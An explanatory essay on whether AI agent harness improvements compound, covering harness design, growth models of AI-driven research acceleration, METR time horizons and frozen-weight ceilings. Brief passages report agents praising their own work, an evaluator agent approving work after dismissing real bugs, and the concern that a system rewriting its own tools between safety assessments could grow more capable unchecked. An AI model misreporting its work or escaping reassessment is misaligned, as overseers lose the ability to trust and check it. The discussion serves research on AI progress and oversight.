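# Agent Harness Improvements: Compounding Gains or One-Time Multipliers

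## What a harness is and what it would mean for its gains to compound

An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software around an AI model that turns it into an agent, a system that works on a task over many steps instead of answering once. A large language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or save a note for later. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, returns the results and ends the run. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, lists the parts as "the loop, tools, context management, and guardrails".

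Developers can rewrite a harness in days, and the same model may then score much higher on the same test even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. The long-term value of such a gain depends on whether it compounds. A one-time multiplier raises capability without changing the later rate of progress, while a compounding gain makes the next improvement larger or quicker to find.

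### One bug fix, step by step

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, through a small repair that starts from a failing test. OpenAI's agent Codex runs on the same kind of loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents what passes between the program and the model at each stage.

The harness writes a prompt before the model produces any output. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions for the particular model, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call.

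In the Qwen Code example, the model generates a request to run the test. The harness runs the command, appends the terminal output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then generates a confirmation that the test fails and a request for the relevant source files. Its next requests are to edit one of those files and then to run the test again, and the loop continues until the tests pass.

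The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call resends the whole history. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A hundred-step repair ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about five million in total. Codex makes each old prompt an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. The history still fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens in a single call, and Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use it up. Past a set threshold, Codex therefore compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version the user had to type a command to trigger this, but now it happens automatically. If compaction drops a detail, such as an approach that has already failed, the agent may have to discover it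 again. Anthropic calls the broader work of choosing what goes into the window "context engineering".

The run stops when the model outputs a message with no tool call, whether or not the bug is fixed. A stricter harness might require a passing test before returning control, or cap the number of retries, and the same model would then finish a different share of its tasks.

### Four families of component

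Surveys divide the harness in different ways. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness and split the harness into six parts: observation, context, control loop, action, stored state, and verification. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time t as

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

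where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For asking what adds to what, four families are enough, with the wording of prompts running through all of them.

Tools let the agent act. The simplest is a shell, which runs typed commands. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only a shell and a text editor to reach 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Anthropic says this was the best result at the time. Memory keeps information outside the context window. A simple example is a folder of notes that the agent writes and later rereads, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%.

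Search and selection means making several attempts and keeping the best. For example, a coding agent might write five candidate patches, run the tests on each and submit one that passes. The last family divides the work among multiple agents. In a harness that an engineer at Anthropic built for producing whole applications, a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and reports bugs. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work, and the engineer found it much easier to tune a second agent to be sceptical. When asked to build a retro game maker, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game was playable, while the single agent's game did not respond to input. Each was run only once, so this example is very weak evidence of how much the harness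 helps in general.

The families overlap. The evaluator in that system is both a second agent and a method of selection, so it is hard to tell which family produced the gain.

### Three questions that often run together

People who ask whether harness gains compound may have any of three things in mind.

Testing two harness components separately doesn't show how much they will help together. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in a minimal harness, 60 with a test runner added, and 50 with a memory folder added instead. If the two additions fix different failures, the model solves 70 tasks with both. If the folder only helps on tasks that the test runner would have solved anyway, the total stays at 60. If the additions fix different failures and some further tasks need both, the total is above 70.

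Can AI improve harnesses recursively? Ren and colleagues write the process, slightly simplified, as

Σ_{t+1} = U(Σ_1, …, Σ_t, E_t), with θ_{t+1} = θ_t

Here E_t is what the agent produces by running with its current scaffold, such as logs, critiques and proposed edits, and U is the procedure that turns this into a new scaffold. The weights stay fixed. Because E_t depends on Σ_t, a better harness can lead to a better edit, but the equation does not guarantee it. An AI might improve a harness in each of ten rounds and be no better at improving it in the tenth than in the first. That would be useful automation, but not a compounding gain. Skill at editing harnesses may also differ from skill at the tasks themselves, and *EVO-BENCH* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes to measure harness editing as a separate capability.

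A new model can make a harness component unnecessary or more useful, and Anthropic's products provide an example of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as its context window filled, so engineers added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic describes the resets as "dead weight". Compaction became more useful with newer models. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% in the same setup. Some of that rise must reflect better models, but Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the extra budget, so compaction was a component that the older model could not yet use.

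Harnesses in general can also stay useful even when individual components do not. The engineer who built the three-agent system for Anthropic dropped several parts and kept others when a stronger model arrived, and concluded that the space of interesting harnesses "moves" as models improve instead of shrinking. On that view, most individual gains are temporary, but developers keep finding replacements. The engineer builds harnesses for a living, which may bias this conclusion, but it is based on removing the parts of a working harness one at a time.

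The three questions require different comparisons: components on one model, successive rounds of editing on one model, and one harness across several models. Answering one does not settle the others, so all eight combinations of answers are possible. The cases in the table are imaginary.

| Do gains stack? | Does AI improve harnesses recursively? | Do gains survive the next model? | What it could look like |
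|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Each better harness finds further additions faster, and new models start from the accumulated result. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The harness climbs through its own edits for months, then a new model does it all unaided and the climb starts again. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Engineers add tools, memory and search whose benefits sum and last, but AI-written edits go nowhere. |
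| Yes | No | No | A bundle of patches covers one model's separate weaknesses. The next model lacks them. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Only the search procedure matters, and agents keep finding better versions of it that work on any model. |
| No | Yes | No | Agents keep refining one component, but around the quirks of a single model. |
| No | No | Yes | A shell supplies nearly the whole gain. Nothing adds to it, and every later model still needs one. |
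| No | No | No | One prompting trick does what the other components do, and the next model does it unprompted. |

Recursion would make growth self-reinforcing. Survival determines whether the process has to start over with each new model. Stacking mostly affects how much a harness can contribute in total, so an experiment in which the gains from memory and tools add together is weak evidence for any kind of acceleration.

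### The bitter lesson, read two ways

Both sides of the argument over whether gains survive appeal to the same short essay, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which predates today's agents. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a wide margin. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go followed the same course some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first but then plateaus and even holds back progress, and a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

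A harness looks a lot like the losing side, because someone has decided how a task should go and written it down as a planner, a checklist or a rule for when to start afresh. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, concluded that "the ideal harness is no harness". Brown's main example was the elaborate systems engineers had built to get something like reasoning out of GPT-4o by calling it many times. Models with reasoning trained in later did as well or better when simply given the question. Brown expected current scaffolds to become unnecessary too, but granted that a product team should use one if it helps today, as long as the team doesn't spend six months building it.

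The other reading starts from the essay's recommendation of search and learning, the two methods that Sutton says "seem to scale arbitrarily". A model with frozen weights can't learn by updating them, but it can still take part in a search, and the harness is one place to run that search. Lecture notes in Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture* give examples from games. In Go, a learned model combined with search during play did substantially better than the learned model alone, and planning during play also brought large gains in poker. Slides from a 2026 Stanford lecture forecast much more computation at the time of answering and billions of persistent agents that share knowledge, then quote the essay's opening sentence.

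Developers can also use search to improve the harness itself. Sutton wrote that they should build in only the methods for finding good approximations, and that the search "should be by our methods, not by us". Haldar applies this idea to harnesses in *Meta-Harness*, a blog post about a system of the same name. The system uses a coding agent that reads the files from earlier attempts, works out where they failed and writes new harnesses. These beat the strongest handmade harnesses in text classification, mathematics and coding. Haldar calls this "very bitter-lesson-pilled" because search and computation outdid custom engineering.

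One way to sort components between the two readings is to ask whether they can use more computation. A procedure that writes five patches can use it to write fifty, but an instruction to read the documentation first has no use for it. The harness still has to tell good patches from bad, which is easy with a reliable test and much harder without one. At first, the evaluator in Anthropic's application-building harness identified real bugs, then dismissed them and approved the work. Its developers went through several rounds of tuning to correct this.

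The essay leaves open where the search should take place, so the second reading is weaker than it looks. In Brown's example, one kind of search moved from the harness into the model. Brown also told Latent Space that OpenAI was working on scaling up computation at answering time "by a ton" and on having many agents cooperate and compete, and complained that past multi-agent research had relied too much on heuristics. So one can believe both that search will matter more and more and that today's harnesses will mostly disappear.

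### Unhobbling

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the more optimistic view of these gains its best-known name, "unhobbling". *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, splits AI progress into more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling, which means removing obvious limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. The standard illustration was a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting a model write out its steps was a small change that removed this restriction.

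The idea covered harness components, such as scaffolding and tools, but also longer context windows and extra training after the main training run, which changes the model's weights. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench problems on its own and 14 to 23% inside the harness of Devin, an early coding agent.

The word "unhobbling" suggests a one-time gain, because removing a horse's hobble lets it run at its natural speed but can't be repeated. Aschenbrenner's phrases "step-changes" and "low-hanging fruit" also suggest this. The chapter estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together multiply effective compute by ten every year. It also cites a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that techniques such as scaffolding and tool use were typically equivalent to 5 to 30 times more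 effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, that is roughly 8 to 18 months of progress. A lab that adopts these techniques would reach every later milestone that much sooner, but would then continue at its old pace.

But a series of one-time gains may still look like a steady trend for years, because a stronger model can run into limitations that never mattered for a weaker one, which failed long before reaching them. Some limitations can also be removed gradually. Aschenbrenner thought that models in 2024 could make coherent use of only hundreds of tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions would correspond to months. The estimate of what this longer reasoning was worth came from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play substituted for one order of magnitude more in training. If something similar held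 for language models, four orders of magnitude more reasoning would match roughly three orders of magnitude more training. That gain is far larger than a single step, but still finite. Much of it was also trained into the weights when reasoning models arrived.

### Acceleration through software alone

Ren and colleagues trace the idea that machines might speed up their own development to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design more capable successors. Situational Awareness gives the modern version, in which millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The usual objection is that physical inputs would slow this progress, because new chips need factories and power, and a new frontier model needs a long and costly training run.

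Editing a harness requires neither new chips nor further training of the model, so harnesses are a natural place to look for acceleration through software alone. If AI can improve harnesses recursively and the gains last, a company with a fixed stock of chips and a frozen model could still speed up its progress, perhaps faster than outsiders could follow. If the gains are one-time multipliers, dangerous and useful capabilities both arrive earlier than the model alone would suggest, but the pace afterwards still depends on training and hardware. An intermediate possibility is that each improvement helps produce the next, but the gains shrink over time. How this plays out depends on how quickly the returns to further effort diminish and on how much any harness can draw from fixed weights. Harnesses that never improve themselves could still contribute to acceleration if they make the people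 and agents who build the next model more productive.

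## Growth models: when repeated improvement accelerates and when it levels off

If a better harness doubles the length of task an agent can handle, the time this saves depends on how fast models are improving anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to this human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

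On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. If H₀ is the horizon today and T is the doubling time, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

A harness that multiplies the horizon by k shifts this curve to the left:

k · H(t) = H(t + T · log₂ k)

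The gain in time is therefore T · log₂ k. The table shows this gain for the current doubling time and for the slower doubling time of around seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Harness multiplies the horizon by | Time gained, doubling every 3.6 months | Time gained, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
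| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

A company whose harness doubles the horizon stays 3.6 months ahead of an otherwise identical company until a new model makes that harness unnecessary. This lead is about half as long as the same multiplier gave on the older trend, so a harness gain of a given size produces a shorter lead as models improve faster.

If developers found one extra doubling from harnesses every year, the combined doubling time would fall from 3.6 to about 2.8 months and stay there. Progress would keep speeding up only if these gains kept becoming more frequent or larger. The 3.6 months already includes some harness progress, because METR tests every model inside a harness and picks a suitable one for each, such as a ReAct loop, Claude Code or Codex. Adding past harness gains to the trend would count them twice.

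The formula treats every doubling as equal, which is only roughly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a large multiplier measured on a weak model with a short horizon may not carry over to a model that already handles day-long tasks.

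Errors in the human times, however, have little effect on the distinction between level and rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. By the formula above, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to 4.3 months, so the error shifts the line as a harness would. An error that affects all tasks alike also cancels out when the same model runs the same tasks in two harnesses.

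### When the agent does the research

The trend described so far does not depend on what the agents can do. The standard model of acceleration through software alone is in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. It models what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except hardware: training algorithms, data, prompts and harnesses.

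Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total time for any number of them never exceeds 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows if the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time, and accelerates if it grows more slowly.

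The returns parameter, r, generalises this. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort, counting all past work, doubles once. With S for the level of software, C for cumulative effort, and units chosen to remove constants,

S = C^r

Since AI does the research, effort accumulates at a speed proportional to S. The growth rate of software is then

(dS/dt) / S = r · S / C = r · C^(r−1)

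When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as work accumulates. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and when r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson give two examples that start from a doubling time of one month. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even at r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware combined.

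This feedback also changes what a single harness gain is worth. Suppose a new harness permanently doubles every agent's research output, with no further improvement. On the METR trend, a doubling was worth 3.6 months. In the feedback model, effort accumulates twice as fast from then on, so every later step takes half as long as it otherwise would, whether r is above or below 1. Only r determines if the steps get shorter over time, and a one-time harness gain does not change it.

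### How the model treats gains without retraining

Eth and Davidson cite harness improvements as one reason to raise the estimate of r, because a better harness multiplies the benefit of a better training algorithm. They also describe harness improvements as a possible way around a shortage of chips, and as something that could keep progress going while a new model trains. Training can cause long delays. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, the total can't exceed 20 months however many runs there are, but even a few runs take most of a year.

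Little evidence supports the adjustment to r. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, including fine-tuning as well as harnesses, were equivalent to tripling training compute each year. Anthropic's figure for better training algorithms was 2.8-fold. If the two contributions are about equal, counting both roughly doubles r.

When software is the product of two parts, S = A × B, and each part grows as a power of cumulative effort, the two powers add. If training algorithms and harnesses each had an r of 0.7, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would have an r of 1.4, which is enough to accelerate. If harnesses later could not be improved further, r would drop back to 0.7 and progress would start to fade. An AI company with a frozen model would have only the harness part from the beginning. So harness improvement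 could contribute to a wider acceleration even if it fades when the weights are fixed, and evidence for that acceleration is only weak evidence about frozen models.

None of these estimates of r is for harnesses alone. The main one is for image recognition. Researchers at Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and found a central value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's overall guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, while automated researchers on fixed chips would not. They place r higher in that range if prompting and harnesses "can go a long way".

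In November 2026 Davidson reassessed the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* and moved moderately towards expecting acceleration. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", mostly because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the loop. Most of the post's evidence concerns AI's help with AI research in general, including training new models.

### Two runs from the same start

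The two runs below are invented examples in which the model stays fixed and the agent works only on its own harness. In both, doubling the quality of the harness doubles the agent's research output, output stays constant during each doubling, as in the toy version, and the first doubling takes 30 days at r = 2. In the first run, r always stays at 2. In the second, the harness can improve at most 32-fold, so r stays at 2 for two doublings, then drops to 1, ½, ¼ and finally zero.

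| Doubling | Level reached | Constant r = 2: days taken | Bounded harness: r | Bounded harness: days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 2nd | 4× | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| 3rd | 8× | 15 | 1 | 36 |
| 4th | 16× | 11 | ½ | 109 |
| 5th | 32× | 7.5 | ¼ | 1,086 |
| 6th | 64× | 5 | 0 | never |

Doubling the harness requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 1.41 at r = 2 and 16 at r = ¼. The bounded run starts with one unit of past work, so its successive doublings require totals of 1.41, 2, 4, 16 and 256 units. The last doubling alone requires 240 units, compared with 0.41 for the first. By then the agent works 16 times as fast as at the start, but the last doubling still takes almost three years.

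With constant r, the harness passes 32× on day 84, and in theory it would pass every finite level by about day 102. Real software can't do this because, as Eth and Davidson point out, a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. They conclude that r must eventually reach zero, but they don't know how far off that point is. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model therefore includes the distance to the limits of software as a separate parameter.

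The two runs are identical for the first 51 days. An experimenter who stopped there would have seen a harness improve faster and faster but could not tell which run it was. METR cites the same difficulty as one reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its time horizon data. With only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it levels off. The bounded run is still useful in practice, since it multiplies the agent's output by 16 in about six and a half months before growth more or less stops.

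### The frozen-weight ceiling

In the runs above, the 32-fold limit was simply put in by hand. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, try to say when an agent that keeps revising its own work must meet such a limit. They start from a quality score V that runs from 0 to 1. Call the first draft z₀ and the expected gain in round t η_t. If every round brings some gain, then

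η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

If the maximum score is 1, an agent whose first draft scores 0.4 can gain at most 0.6, however long it works. At 0.05 a round, it would reach the maximum after 12 rounds. If the rounds continue forever, the gains must shrink towards zero. The same holds for any fixed ceiling B below 1. An agent that could gain at least some fixed positive amount in every round, forever, would have no fixed ceiling.

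Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use a short proof to draw attention to the set of edits that the agent can reach. An agent that only resamples patches with the same tools is searching a fixed set, so its gains must fade. But if the agent writes a script that isolates one failing test, and keeps the script for later rounds, it can check patches that it couldn't check before. This expands the set of reachable edits without changing the model's weights.

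They therefore distinguish three activities that people often lump together. More computation in a fixed harness searches the existing set. Training the model while it is in use can raise the ceiling itself. Rewriting the harness falls in between, because it may extend what the agent can reach while the model still limits how far this goes. They state that middle case with two assumptions, where W stands for the frozen weights and C for a harness that can change:

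- **M1:** rewriting C can enlarge the set of solutions that the system can reach, with W unchanged.
- **M2:** there is a value V*(W) that no solution can exceed, whatever harness the model constructs.

The system therefore levels off at or below V*(W), the frozen-weight ceiling, and can go beyond it only if its weights or architecture change. Under M1, the harness can still matter a great deal below that ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that, because AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, a system that rewrites its own tools between assessments could become more capable without anyone checking it again.

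The ceiling comes from M2, an openly stated assumption, and the computer check of the proofs covers only the algebra. Some form of M2 is easy to accept, since a tiny model that produces gibberish will not do useful research in any harness it could write for itself. The limit for a capable model is much harder to determine. The proof doesn't give a value for V*(W), so an agent now at 0.5 might have a ceiling of 0.55 or 0.99.

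The inequality doesn't determine the speed of improvement either. If the agent that starts at 0.4 has a ceiling of 1 and its gains halve each round, it covers 97% of the remaining distance in five rounds. If each gain is instead 0.1% smaller than the last, it needs about 3,000 rounds to cover 95%, and its progress looks almost constant over the first hundred. Gains also don't have to shrink steadily. The agent could gain next to nothing for fifty rounds, then write a useful tool and jump by 0.3, without violating the inequality.

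M2 covers only harnesses that the model can construct itself, but an engineer or a stronger model might write a better one. The best performance that any harness could draw from the weights may therefore be higher than the level at which self-improvement stops. Tools make that upper limit hard to locate. A language model that plays chess badly can play very well if its harness includes a chess engine, because the weights then need only be good enough to call the engine. At the extreme, a harness could contain everything required to train another model. The original weights would still be frozen, but the result would be a new model, and its progress would be part of AI research more broadly.

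Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that running several agents and picking the best answer doesn't escape the limit either, because it reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but can't exceed it. Voting could do better if the agents fail on different tasks. The result about picking applies to the quality of one piece of work. Picking can still help a lot over a set of tasks, because the best agent may differ from task to task. If one agent can solve tasks 1 to 60 and another can solve tasks 41 to 90, reliably choosing the right one for each task solves all 90.

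### An experiment that nobody has run

M1 is an empirical claim, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe how to test it. The experimenter would hold one model fixed and give it four harnesses in turn:

- S0 has no tools.
- S1 lets the agent run tests.
- S2 adds searching and retrieving code.
- S3 lets the agent write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

All four harnesses would be tested on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, and the agent would continue even after solving a task. For each harness, the experimenter would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks solved by at least one of a given number of attempts. Coverage is a proxy for the set of reachable solutions, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing harnesses at the same number of attempts would help show whether one solves new tasks or only solves the same ones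 sooner.

If M1 is right, coverage should level off within each of the first three harnesses (S0 to S2), but at a higher level when a harness adds something useful. Only S3 could show a plateau that rises during a run. Flat coverage from S0 to S3 would count against M1. Gains that fade at the same pace in all four harnesses would also count against it, because ordinary diminishing returns from editing, which programmers saw before AI tools, would then explain the pattern without a reachable set.

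They instead ran a smaller experiment in which a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. They repeated each task five times and varied the model and the feedback it received about its last attempt. The average gain in the best score so far fell over the three rounds after the first, from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with Claude Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

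Those figures have the shape the theorem predicts, but they are weak evidence for it. Tasks the agent had already solved contributed zeros to the average, and the remaining tasks were harder. The agent also stopped as soon as it solved a task, so there is no record of what further rounds would have done. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge both problems. More importantly for harnesses, the available tools stayed the same from round to round, so the experiment shows gains shrinking within a fixed setup. Both believers and sceptics about recursive harness improvement would expect that result.

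Even the full experiment would test M1 more directly than M2. If S3 kept finding new solutions for twenty rounds and then stopped, the model might have reached its limit, or it might have failed to think of the next useful tool, which a person could have supplied. Coverage also counts only what the agent solved within a limited number of attempts, so it is a lower bound on what was reachable.

### Scores that have to flatten

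The inequality has a more basic weakness as an argument about capability, because it starts from a score that cannot exceed 1. Any such score must level off if it keeps rising, even when the ability it measures grows without limit.

Take an imaginary benchmark made up only of tasks that need one hour of skilled human work. Suppose an agent's time horizon H, in hours, doubles every 3.6 months forever, and its success rate on the benchmark is H / (H + 1), which is one version of the S-shaped curve that METR fits. The scores after each doubling, starting from a one-hour horizon, are

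50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97%

and the gains are 17, 13, 9, 5 and 3 points. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would see strongly diminishing returns within 18 months, during which the horizon grew 32-fold at a perfectly steady pace. The odds of success tell the opposite story with the same results. They run 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on up to 32 to 1, and they double every time.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. If so, neither scale is the true one, and a benchmark can show that one agent is better than another without showing how much better. Whether returns are "diminishing" then depends partly on the choice of scale. The same problem applies to claims of acceleration, since the steady doubling of the odds in the example doesn't show whether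 the agent's usefulness is doubling.

One half of Bobadilla-Suarez's result describes quality that grows without bound. A score between 0 and 1 cannot grow that way, so this half requires an open-ended measure. They acknowledge that the real difficulty is the assumption of a fixed maximum.

Time horizon has no upper limit by definition, since a task can always be longer, but measuring it requires enough tasks that the model can't yet solve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was this wide because the model had solved most of the task suite. METR had added longer tasks only that January, and had human timings for just 5 of the 31 tasks meant to take eight hours or more. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were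 unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues then used new, harder tasks and measured horizons of up to 27 hours. If measured horizons had levelled off that spring, the main reason would probably have been the shortage of hard tasks.

A plateau well below the maximum is more informative. If a frozen model stayed at 70% through many different harnesses, while people or other models solved the remaining tasks, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model's weights limit its score, although someone might still invent a harness that raised it. Scoring errors can also cause a plateau. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first ran their own scorer on patches they knew were correct, it rejected 23 out of 50. Without that check, even an agent that wrote the correct patch every time would have levelled off at 54%.

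## Same model, different harness: how large the gain is

The most direct way to measure what a harness adds is to run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores and costs. A difference too large to be chance must then come from the harness or from how the experimenter connected it to the test. Costs matter because a harness may raise the score only by using many more tokens, or reach the same score for much less money.

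Comparing harnesses on the same model measures the gain at one moment, which is the multiplier k in the growth models. It can't show whether the new harness makes the next one easier to build or whether the gain persists with the next model, because both require measurements over time.

Chance alone can shift an agent's benchmark score by several points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points, yet most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once or twice. A faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark can distort scores even more. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

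### Compute-equivalent gain

Five extra points on a maths test and five on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. To put such gains in one unit, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
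2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues' main example of an agent harness is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), in which a model tries several continuations of a program, tests them and searches further from the promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. They estimate that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 2 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, so LATS improved the score more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute did. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem, because it explored five branches at each of eight depths and called the model twice per branch.

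The estimate for a question-answering test, HotpotQA, is much shakier. LATS scored 71 there and the simple ReAct loop scored 32, a difference of 39 points. Davidson and colleagues had only one comparison between models to go on, a 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they assumed that every 15 points required ten times the compute:

C′ / C = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the same formula would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues call their figure very uncertain.

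Most gains in the survey were above 5, and many were above 20. The highest in its summary was above 3,900, for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, while some techniques gained nothing on some benchmarks. Situational Awareness bases its range of 5 to 30 on this survey. But many of the techniques, including the one with the highest gain, fine-tune the model and so change its weights. Among those that don't, putting solved examples in the prompt gained more than 26 on one benchmark and less on others, and step-by-step reasoning gained more than 9 on many. There was too little data to estimate the gains from two other harnesses, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel.

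Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took every score from other people's papers. Some of their comparisons therefore involve models that differ in more than compute, or models whose developers had not made the best use of their compute. The inventors of a technique may also have picked benchmarks on which it did well. And if a bare model can't do a task at all, such as browsing the web, no amount of training compute would match the harness, so the ratio is meaningless.

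The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built three simple agents that outperformed many complex ones on HumanEval and cost much less. The complex agents they considered included LATS. A harness can therefore show a much larger gain over a single basic prompt than over a cheap agent that calls the same model more than once.

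Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the survey into a forecast of how much more capable a stolen or openly released model might become as outsiders keep adding enhancements. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments. One of the main things they wanted to test was how well enhancements combine. Two tenfold gains would multiply to a hundredfold gain if they were independent, but Davidson and colleagues suspected the true total would be much lower, since otherwise a handful of techniques would soon produce implausibly large gains.

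### A hundredfold difference in cost

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) provided more data. It records the accuracy and cost of agents on a range of benchmarks, and usually runs each model in both a harness made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

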